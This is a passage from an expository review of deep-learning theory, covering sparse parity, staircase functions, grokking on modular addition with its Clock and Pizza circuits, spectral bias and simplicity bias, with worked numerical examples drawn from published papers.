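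The long plateau is easiest to follow in a simplified network that Barak and colleagues could analyse exactly. Its output is the product of several weighted sums, each over its own group of bits with one relevant bit per group. Suppose there are three groups of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. With the loss above, the irrelevant weights have zero slope on average. The slope for a relevant weight is minus the product of the other two relevant weights, so for very small steps each relevant weight w follows

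dw/dt = w²

and therefore w = 1/(1 − t). The network answers reliably only when w outweighs the total from the other 99 bits in its group, which is typically about 10 in size.

| Time | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 99.99% |

At time 0.8 the relevant weights are five times their initial size, but the accuracy is still close to chance. The weights speed up one another's growth, much as the layers of a deep linear network do during its plateaus. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss was flat.

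Such progress requires rich training. A lazy network trains like a linear model with fixed features, and Barak and colleagues cite a result that such a model needs roughly as many features as there are candidate sets, unless its weights are very large. Rich training is still subject to the statistical-query limit, as the number of steps grows roughly as a power of n that increases with k. This power was higher on larger problems than the small experiments suggested. With a limited training set and weight decay, the networks sometimes memorised the examples long before they generalised, a delay better known from modular addition.

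### Rules learned one variable at a time

A target that depends on three bits can be easier to learn than their parity. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares the parity x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. If the input has d bits in total, any linear method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. But a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent can learn the second, though not the first, from a number of examples proportional to d.

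To see why, take a hidden unit with a smooth nonlinear function and small weights. Up to constants that depend on this function, the terms of the target contribute the following to the pull on each weight:

- x₁ pulls on w₁ with strength 1.
- x₁x₂ pulls on w₂ with strength w₁.
- x₁x₂x₃ pulls on w₃ with strength w₁w₂.

When the target is the product alone, the pull on each weight equals the product of the other two. If all three weights are 0.01, the pull is only 0.0001. With the longer target, w₁ grows immediately, which strengthens the pull on w₂. As w₁ and w₂ both grow, the pull on w₃ strengthens too.

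The general condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets this condition because the first four terms introduce every variable in the last. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃ and x₄ appear only together. Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks that see each example once can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target meets this condition. The condition is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions for some symmetric targets. A follow-up, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), analyses targets with leaps, where several new variables are introduced at once, and describes training as a sequence of moves from one saddle point to the next.

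There is a matching result for polynomials of real numbers. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, considered targets of degree p that depend on only r directions in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. A lazy network needs on the order of d^p examples. Their version of gradient descent, which takes one large step on the first layer and then trains only the output layer, needs on the order of

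d²r + dr^p

For 1,000 input numbers, two relevant directions and degree four, the first figure is 10¹² and the second is about two million, ignoring constants. Once the first layer has found the relevant directions, the number of examples needed to learn another polynomial of the same directions does not depend on d.

This works only if the target's average second derivatives involve every relevant direction. The target x₁x₂ meets this condition because its second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1. For x₁x₂x₃, the same derivative is x₃, which averages to zero. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ also fails because its average second derivatives do not involve x₃, and a procedure that takes only one step on the first layer cannot build on x₁ and x₂ to find it. Damian and colleagues showed that without the condition, some polynomials that depend on a single direction require roughly d^(p/2)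 examples, although they used a heuristic to convert statistical queries into numbers of examples.

### Regularities that appear after recoding

Philosophers and cognitive scientists discussed this difficulty before most of these theorems were proved. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) distinguished type-1 regularities, which a learner can find by sampling the data as given, from type-2 regularities, which become statistically visible only after a systematic recoding. Sparse parity fits the second description well. If someone adds the product of every three bits as a new input, one of the 19,600 new inputs equals the answer, and a linear model can find it from the correlations. But the learner does not know in advance which recoding to use, and Clark and Thornton stressed that there are infinitely many possible recodings.

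They argued that type-2 problems are common in nature and that animals and people nevertheless solve them. Their main explanation was that learners reuse representations from earlier, simpler learning, which reduces the remaining search. A staircase target is a clear mathematical example, because learning x₁ makes x₁x₂ easier to detect. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no simpler part to learn first.

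In *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, Chater (1997) objected that the distinction was not well defined. By his analysis, some functions that no computer can calculate count as learnable under both types, while the identity function counts as learnable under neither. The results on parity avoid this problem because they specify the input distribution, the algorithm and its precision, so difficulty can be measured exactly. These results support Clark and Thornton's intuition about hidden regularities, but not their division of all problems into two types.

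### Sensitive functions in transformers

Transformers have difficulty learning even the parity of all the bits, where there is no subset to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to the architecture. They use average sensitivity, which for a function that returns 1 or −1 is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. It is n for the parity of n bits, 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and proportional to √n for a majority vote.

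A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, which takes weighted averages. If the average covers all n positions evenly, flipping one bit changes it by only about 2/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales a unit's inputs to a standard spread, can magnify this change. Earlier researchers used this magnification to construct by hand a transformer that computes parity. Hahn and Rofin proved that the magnification must grow with n unless the weights do, and that it makes the solution fragile. For wide enough transformers and very long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights produces a mean squared error of about 1, the same as always outputting zero.

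Solutions that compute parity therefore occupy very narrow valleys of the loss surface. In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, these valleys became steeper as the inputs got longer. For functions that return the first bit, the majority or the mean, the valleys were orders of magnitude less steep and steepened little with length. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible inputs of random ten-bit functions, the networks' predictions on the remaining inputs produced functions less sensitive than the true ones.

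This is a gap between what a network can express and what training readily finds. It arises here because the solution is fragile even when the relevant subset is known, whereas in the statistical-query argument it arises because the average gradient hardly depends on which subset is relevant. The theorem describes the loss surface for very long inputs, not the path of gradient descent, and covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. In at least some runs, transformers learned parity at the lengths that Hahn and Rofin tested. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, the surface around the weights became much steeper at the same time as the loss fell.

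### Supervised intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the network also learns to produce intermediate results. It can compute the parity of all the bits by updating a running answer, tᵢ = xᵢtᵢ₋₁, starting from t₀ = 1. Each step is an exclusive-or of two values, so its sensitivity does not grow with n. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output every tᵢ in turn, and the surface around its solution remained fairly flat even for about 300 bits.

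Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about generalisation in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. Their upper bound on the population error grows linearly with input length when the transformer writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially when it answers directly. The error itself may grow more slowly than the bound, or not at all. Lintilhac and Shaikh also assume that training finds a solution with weights at least as small, and a loss surface at least as flat, as those of a solution they built by hand.

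*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that learning the parity of an unknown subset takes many training steps without intermediate supervision, but only one gradient update with teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. If the network has to generate the whole chain itself, additional data and consistency checks can still make learning efficient.

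Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect with images in 2017. Each input was a group of k pictures of a straight line, and the answer was whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. One network trained on only this answer for 20,000 steps. Another was also given the slope of every line as a label and trained for 2,500 steps. The network with the extra labels learned much faster, and as k increased, the one without them eventually made no progress.

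Intermediate labels divide the work into smaller parts and also reveal which bits are relevant. Suppose the labels include the running product of the relevant bits up to each position. If bit i is −1 in an example, this product changes sign at position i only if the bit is relevant, so that one example shows whether it is. The final answer is the same function of the input as before, but the labels now contain information that was almost absent from the gradient, and whoever writes them must already know which bits are relevant.

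## Modular addition, a rule found long after memorisation

Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2. Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, for example, 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. As with parity, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, because if one input is fixed, the sum takes every value exactly once as the other varies. The task is a table of p² cells, one for each pair of numbers. A network trained on some of the cells can memorise their answers or learn a rule that also fills in the rest. Either solution can bring the training loss close to zero.

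### Perfect training accuracy, then a long wait

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on twelve tables of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no access to the numbers' digits or order. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. It got almost all the training cells right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100 percent only near step 1,000,000. The loss on those cells rose for most of that time. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

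The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large enough share, accuracy on the training and held-out cells rises almost together. For a table of permutations of five objects, when the training share was around 25 to 30 percent, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. The time to fit the training cells did not grow.

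The operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 has a short formula, but the networks never generalised on it within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. Power and colleagues remark that the data are effectively random to such a network.

### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it has grokked addition. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, to train a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30 percent of the table for p = 113, or about 3,830 of 12,769 pairs.

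The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a has the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn has no effect, just as adding p has no effect modulo p. The network computes this in three steps:

- The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of both angles.
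- The attention and hidden layers multiply these and combine the products through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
- The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. If p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, the number 3 has an angle of 216 degrees and 4 has an angle of 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2.

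| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second widens the gap to the highest-scoring wrong answer. The wider gap matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. With k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks with different starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

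### Tests of the mechanism

To test whether the network relies on its periodic weights, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably. Removing all the other wave components lowered the loss by 70 percent, so those components were adding only noise.

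A similar test on the hidden layer gave the same result. The output weights depend almost entirely on ten directions in that layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Nanda and colleagues then applied two of these ablations at points throughout training. The restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies that the final network uses. The excluded loss is the loss on the training cells without those frequencies, so it measures how well the network does by memorisation alone. The two losses divide the run into three phases.

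| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the sum of squared weights fell sharply |

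During the second phase, the network increasingly used the waves to answer even the cells it had memorised. The test loss stayed high because the stored answers still interfered with the rule on new cells. The sudden improvement came from removing the remaining memorised answers, after the rule had been growing for thousands of passes. Similarly, in sparse parity the relevant weights grow steadily while accuracy is at chance. However, both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the network will end up with, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the change would come.

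### Why waves suit this table

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks learn waves when other solutions fit equally well. Their answer uses the bias towards a large margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, for a given total size of the weights.

They studied a network with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit squares its input. A unit has a weight u for each value of a, a weight v for each value of b and an output weight w for each candidate c. It adds

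(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of c. Expanding the square gives u_a², v_b² and 2u_a v_b. The first two terms depend on only one of the numbers, so averaged over the table they cannot favour the correct answer. The product term can. The next step uses the symmetry of the table: raising a by 1 always raises the answer by 1. A wave shifted by one position is still a wave of the same frequency, so when one splits u, v and w into waves, different frequencies do not mix. The unit's average margin is then proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of three amplitudes, one from each list of weights.

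Such a sum is largest when a unit puts all its weight on one frequency. If the unit instead divides its squared weight equally among m frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √m and each product by a factor of m√m. The m products then add up to only 1/√m of what one frequency would give, so a unit that divides its squared weight equally among four frequencies has half the margin of a unit that uses one.

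The network as a whole needs many frequencies, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With p = 113 and a single frequency, that answer scores 0.9985 and the correct one scores 1. Sharing the same total evenly among all 56 frequencies gives every wrong answer a score of about −0.009. Morwani and colleagues proved that any network with the maximum margin consists of single-frequency units and uses every frequency at least once. They also constructed an exact solution whose weights are not sparse in frequency, and it has a smaller margin. For sparse parity, the same method gives units with equal-sized weights on only the relevant bits.

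Their theorem assumes that the network trains on the complete table and that weight size is measured in a particular way. In experiments using that measure, units converged almost exactly to single frequencies. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, about 90 percent of a typical unit's strength was in one frequency. Because the theorem assumes the complete table, it does not explain how a network fills in missing cells or why this takes so long. It also predicts all 56 frequencies for p = 113, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used three to five. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) examines how training arrives at the waves. It analyses a similar network with squaring units, in which the frequencies appear one at a time as training moves from one saddle point to the next, but it describes a precise general theory of how they emerge as an open problem.

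Without zero, multiplication modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 adds the exponents 3 and 2, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2. A network given only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two tasks. Earlier work had reported that networks needed all frequencies for multiplication and seemed to use a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from looking for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the embedding is again made of a few waves.

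### Different circuits for the same sum

The symmetry of the table only partly determines the circuit. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the name "Clock algorithm" for the method described above and reports that networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues often learn a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but it uses the midpoint of two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines. In the example with p = 5, the points for 3 and 4 are at 216 and 288 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 252 degrees. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 72 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method works poorly when two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close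 to the centre and gives only a faint signal, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

The network switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as its width and attention strength varied. The data and the loss were the same in each case, so the architecture determined which algorithm the network learned. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

How much the circuits differ depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several partial measurements. It also notes that one-layer fully connected networks use all the available frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts, but one-layer transformers use far fewer. The task's symmetry thus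 explains fairly well why networks use waves, but it does not determine how many waves a network uses or how it combines them.

### Weight decay and the cost of a table

One explanation for why the rule arrives so late compares the total squared weight each solution needs. A stored table needs more weight for every cell it contains, while the rule needs the same amount however many cells it covers. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient barely favours either solution, but weight decay keeps shrinking both, and the network relies increasingly on the one that gives the same confidence with less weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this explanation, treating memorisation as a circuit that forms quickly and the general rule as one that forms slowly but needs less weight.

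Several observations support this explanation. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights fell as the rule replaced the table. Less weight decay made the delay much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation their networks did not grok at all. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on the permutation table. However, pulling the weights towards their starting values worked almost as well as pulling them towards zero, and their famous run on division used no weight decay, so a preference for small weights can only be part of the reason.

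A linear classifier can reproduce both results. Take the earlier example with one training input (1, 2), label 1, loss e^(−s) and starting weights (3, 0), and suppose the true label is the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. The classifier gets the training example right from the start. The new input (−1, 1) should be positive, but the starting weights give it −3. Of this, −3.6 comes from a part of the weights that the loss gradient never changes. The other part pushes the output up, but it grows so slowly that the classifier gets the new input right only after about 13 million steps. If weight decay removes 0.1 percent of every weight at each step, the first part shrinks and the classifier needs only about 1,000 steps. Weight decay therefore makes the delay about 13,000 times shorter, though the classifier eventually generalises without it. It is unknown whether something similar happened in the division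 run.

Such delays also occur outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found them in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarities between examples. On algorithmic tables, they could induce a delay by extending each input with numbers that contained only spurious information.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay through the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss looks like an L, because it is low for all large enough weights. The test loss looks like a U, because it is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training set quickly and then drift slowly towards the bottom of the U. The researchers used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and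 to eliminate it on algorithmic tables. They still attributed the dramatic form of grokking on those tables to the learning of new internal features.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Other researchers explain the delay as a shift from lazy to rich training. At first the network's features barely change and represent the numbers as unrelated symbols, so fitting some cells does little to help the network predict the others. The network generalises only once its features have come to represent the numbers as arranged in circles.

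*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reviews two versions of this account from 2024. In one, the delay depends on the scale of the network's output, how well its initial features suit the task and the amount of data. The other is a proof that large starting weights combined with small weight decay can give training one bias early and a different one late, which produces grokking in specific models. Song and Ye also cite a demonstration in which a network with a fixed circular embedding generalised immediately. This is good evidence that much of the delay in modular addition is the time needed to find the circle. But linear models can show a delay without learning any features, so the time needed to find features cannot be the only cause of late generalisation.

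The accounts are largely compatible. Weight decay can push a network out of lazy training, and the waves it then learns also need smaller weights than a memorised table.

### A race between two timescales

Some networks skip memorisation, and the resources needed to store a table do not explain why. Song and Ye tested whether this depends on which solution a network can reach sooner. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table modulo each of ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds for each combination of width and prime. For each network size, they measured generalisation time as the number of passes needed to reach 99 percent accuracy on the unseen half of the table. They measured memorisation time in separate runs on random data with the same number of bits to store, as the number of passes needed to reach 99 percent training accuracy.

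Very small networks learned neither half of the table. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, and still larger ones memorised first. Storage capacity did not set the boundary between generalising without delay and memorising first. The measured capacity of these networks was about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 107, a network with about 137,000 weights could have stored its training labels 2.8 times over, but it generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs.

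Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill, and was roughly proportional to e^(11f). Doubling a network's size so that f falls from 0.4 to 0.2 makes memorisation about nine times as fast but generalisation only about twice as fast, so larger networks can memorise the addition table before they learn the rule. Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run showed a delay between memorisation and generalisation. However, the delay typically began at a size about 32 percent smaller than the one at which the times were equal.

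The table grows roughly as p², which slows memorisation for larger primes. Song and Ye extrapolated their fitted curves and predicted that above p ≈ 168 (95 percent interval 149 to 193), no network of any size would grok in every run. They found exceptions at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none among the network sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199. Individual runs could still show a delay, as 30 of 190 did at p = 199.

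Song and Ye counted any positive delay as grokking, and near the boundary the shortest delay in ten runs was often between one and five passes, far smaller than the thousandfold gap of 2022. The generalisation time also includes any memorisation that happens along the way. When they varied the network's depth or the scale of its starting weights, too few runs gave a usable comparison. The missing result for starting weights is particularly important because they are central to the lazy-to-rich account. The race predicts well when a delay appears, but it does not explain what moves a network from the memorised table to the rule.

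### Grokking in large-scale pretraining

Large language models are normally trained on most of their text about once, not repeatedly for a long time on a small set of memorised examples. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these conditions in ten versions of OLMoE saved at equal intervals during training. OLMoE is an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, in which each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks.

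They found only a local version of what was seen in 2022, when most of the data was memorised together and accuracy on most test questions rose together later. They grouped training passages by when the loss on them became low and stable, and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly for good. After pairing the groups by similarity of content, they found that benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. Over the same period, different passages came to follow more similar routes through the experts, which suggests that the model was reusing more of its computation.

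This is weak evidence for grokking in the original sense. Li and colleagues changed the definition by comparing the loss on training text with benchmark accuracy after further fine-tuning, rather than with the loss on unseen text of the same kind. A low loss on a passage also need not mean memorisation if the model has seen it only once or not yet at all, and they acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation. Questions selected because the model starts answering them reliably at a certain step will show a jump in accuracy at about that step. The delay between low loss on a passage and better benchmark answers may be real, but it could arise because the benchmark questions require skills that take longer to learn than predicting the passage.

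## Images in which several features predict the label

Photographs usually have several properties, or features, that predict the label, whereas modular addition has a single rule that covers the whole table. Suppose that every triangle in a training set is red and labelled A, and every square is blue and labelled B. A network can reach zero training loss by sorting by colour, by shape or by a mixture of the two. These solutions also have the same population loss, because the source of the images never produces a blue triangle or a red square. To find out which feature a network relies on, one has to test it on images from a different source or examine its internal workings.

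In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 images of coloured, textured shapes in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. They then froze each network and trained a probe, a simple linear model, to read a feature from the activity of one layer. The probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but did considerably worse on shape. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read than texture. Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order in untrained networks, so training favoured whatever was already easiest to extract.

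### Slow components before fast ones

The theory is clearest for a curve on a line. Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave, with one cycle between x = 0 and x = 1, and a fast wave with ten cycles. In lazy training the neural tangent kernel stays constant, and with squared error the network's remaining error splits into components that do not affect one another. The size c of each component follows

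c(t) = c(0)e^(−λt)

where t is training time. The rate λ depends on the kernel and on the component's shape, but not on its height.

Slow components usually have a larger λ because a training step at one input also changes the output at neighbouring inputs. For a slow wave, the neighbours need nearly the same correction, so the steps add up. But for a fast wave, inputs half a cycle apart need opposite corrections, so the steps partly cancel. Suppose λ is 1 for the slow wave and 0.01 for the fast one. The slow error then halves every 0.69 units of time and the fast error every 69. At time 5, less than 1 percent of the slow error remains, but 95 percent of the fast error does. Making the fast wave ten times as high would not make its error halve any sooner or later. In deep linear networks with small starting weights, by contrast, stronger modes grow sooner.

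*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) uses this kind of decomposition to define spectral bias, the tendency of low-frequency errors to decay faster. Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues measured it in a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer. They trained the network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitude rose from 0.1 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest.

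Rahaman and colleagues' explanation does not require a constant kernel. A function that oscillates rapidly has steep slopes. The size of the weights limits how steep the slopes can be, and the weights grow only gradually during training. In their runs, the layers' largest singular values increased as the network fitted higher frequencies. They also found that small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies most. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) emphasises that the weight settings that produce high frequencies occupy a vanishingly small part of weight space.

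The order in which a network learns can protect it from noise. Rahaman and colleagues took handwritten digits from two classes and added noise to the labels in the form of a wave. Low-frequency noise raised the lowest loss the network reached on held-out digits, but high-frequency noise barely affected it, because the network fitted the true labels first. In one run, it had fitted them after about 200 steps and only later began to fit the noise. Image classifiers trained by Arpit and colleagues also fitted true labels before false ones.

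"Frequency" here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail in a picture is. Parity is an extreme case, since flipping any relevant bit reverses the answer. A task's frequency also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the network receives sin(20πx) and cos(20πx) as extra inputs, a wave of that frequency becomes a linear function of them and is easy to learn. Something similar happens when the inputs lie on a curve that winds through a high-dimensional space. Points far apart along the curve can then be close together in the space, so a function that oscillates along the curve may vary slowly across the space. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learned high frequencies more easily on such curves.

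### From linear classifiers to finer statistics

Image classifiers also start with something simple. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label. The share of the network's performance that L explains is

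[I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)] / I(F;Y)

where I(F;Y|L) is the information that F still gives about the label once L is known. The share is 1 if the network adds nothing to the linear classifier.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the best linear classifier, that classifier explained 80 percent of its performance. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained only 31 percent. The network retained this linear part even after it had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues found a less distinct sequence among nonlinear models. When an 18-layer network first performed as well as a six-layer convolutional network, the six-layer network explained 72 percent of the larger network's performance, compared with 40 percent for a random classifier of equal accuracy. They did not establish why the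 linear phase occurs. Spectral bias is a plausible reason, since a linear function does not oscillate.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, generated artificial images for each class of CIFAR-10 that preserved some statistics of the real ones. The crudest set preserved only each class's average image and covariances, which describe how pairs of pixel values vary together. They trained ResNet-18 on each set and tested it on real photographs throughout training.

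| Training images | Statistics preserved in each class | Steps during which test accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Averages and covariances only | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

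For the first 50 steps, the network would have learned about as much from coloured noise with the same averages and covariances as the real images. Relations among three or more pixels mattered only later. The order was the same in a vision transformer and in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on small random starting weights. Refinetti and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10.

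Even a single unit, whose boundary is always a straight line (or flat surface), comes to depend on more detailed properties of the data as it trains. At first its weights point along the difference between the two class averages. Then they take account of the variation within each class. If the averages differ equally in two uncorrelated input numbers, but the first has ten times the variance of the second, the unit at first weights both equally and later gives the second ten times the weight. Higher-order statistics affect the boundary's direction last. The function is no more complex at the end, so this is not just a progression from linear to nonlinear functions.

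### Useful features that networks ignore

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that a network that learns simple features first may not go on to learn the others. The experiment used images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. GoogLeNet could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 percent accuracy. But when GoogLeNet and three other convolutional networks trained on the stacked images, all four reached 100 percent accuracy by relying entirely on the digits. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs almost unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

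The digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs, so a network could ignore the photographs without losing accuracy on this source. Shah and colleagues removed this difference in reliability by using artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to use it. One piece is enough when the classes lie on opposite sides of a point on a line. If the classes alternate in five bands, called slabs, the classifier needs four pieces. When the data had one linear feature and 249 banded ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear feature.

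In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly for only 95 percent of examples, while each of many seven-slab features was always correct. Six fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent on the training data but between 94 and 95 percent on new examples, so they must have fitted most of the linear feature's errors in some way that did not carry over. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the training data, the same networks reached 100 percent on new examples. The structure of the task alone therefore cannot explain why the networks missed the solution with lower population loss, because they could express it and gradient descent could find it when no easier feature was present.

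Relying on one feature also makes a network fragile. A small change to that feature was enough to fool these networks, whereas someone would have to alter many features at once to fool a classifier that used all 50 in the main artificial datasets. For the stacked images, Shah and colleagues found a single small alteration that fooled the network across images, and 99.3 percent of it fell on the digits.

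Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained with hinge loss for a fixed number of steps. Hinge loss is exactly zero once an example's score passes a threshold. When the linear feature alone takes every score past that threshold, the gradient vanishes and the network does not learn the second feature. Using both features would give a larger margin, but the proof does not conflict with the theorems that gradient descent favours a large margin, because those theorems describe the limit of long training on losses with an exponential tail.

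### Gradient starvation

Log loss has a similar effect, although it never reaches zero. The gradient for every weight contains the factor 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the score of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5. A feature that quickly raises the score from 0 to 5 therefore shrinks the gradient for the weights on every other feature about 75-fold. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it in 2021.

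Suppose each image consists of two numbers that always have the sign of the label, the first of size 3 and the second of size 1. A linear model that starts at zero gives them weights in the ratio 3:1, so they contribute to the score in the ratio 9:1. When the score is 5, the first number contributes 4.5 and the second 0.5. In the squared model from the linear case, where each weight is the square of a trained number, the weights grow as εe^(3S) and εe^S. With ε = 0.0001, the contributions at the same score are 4.997 and 0.003. The second number predicts the label perfectly, but the model barely uses it because very little error was left to correct by the time its weight could have grown.

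### Texture and shape

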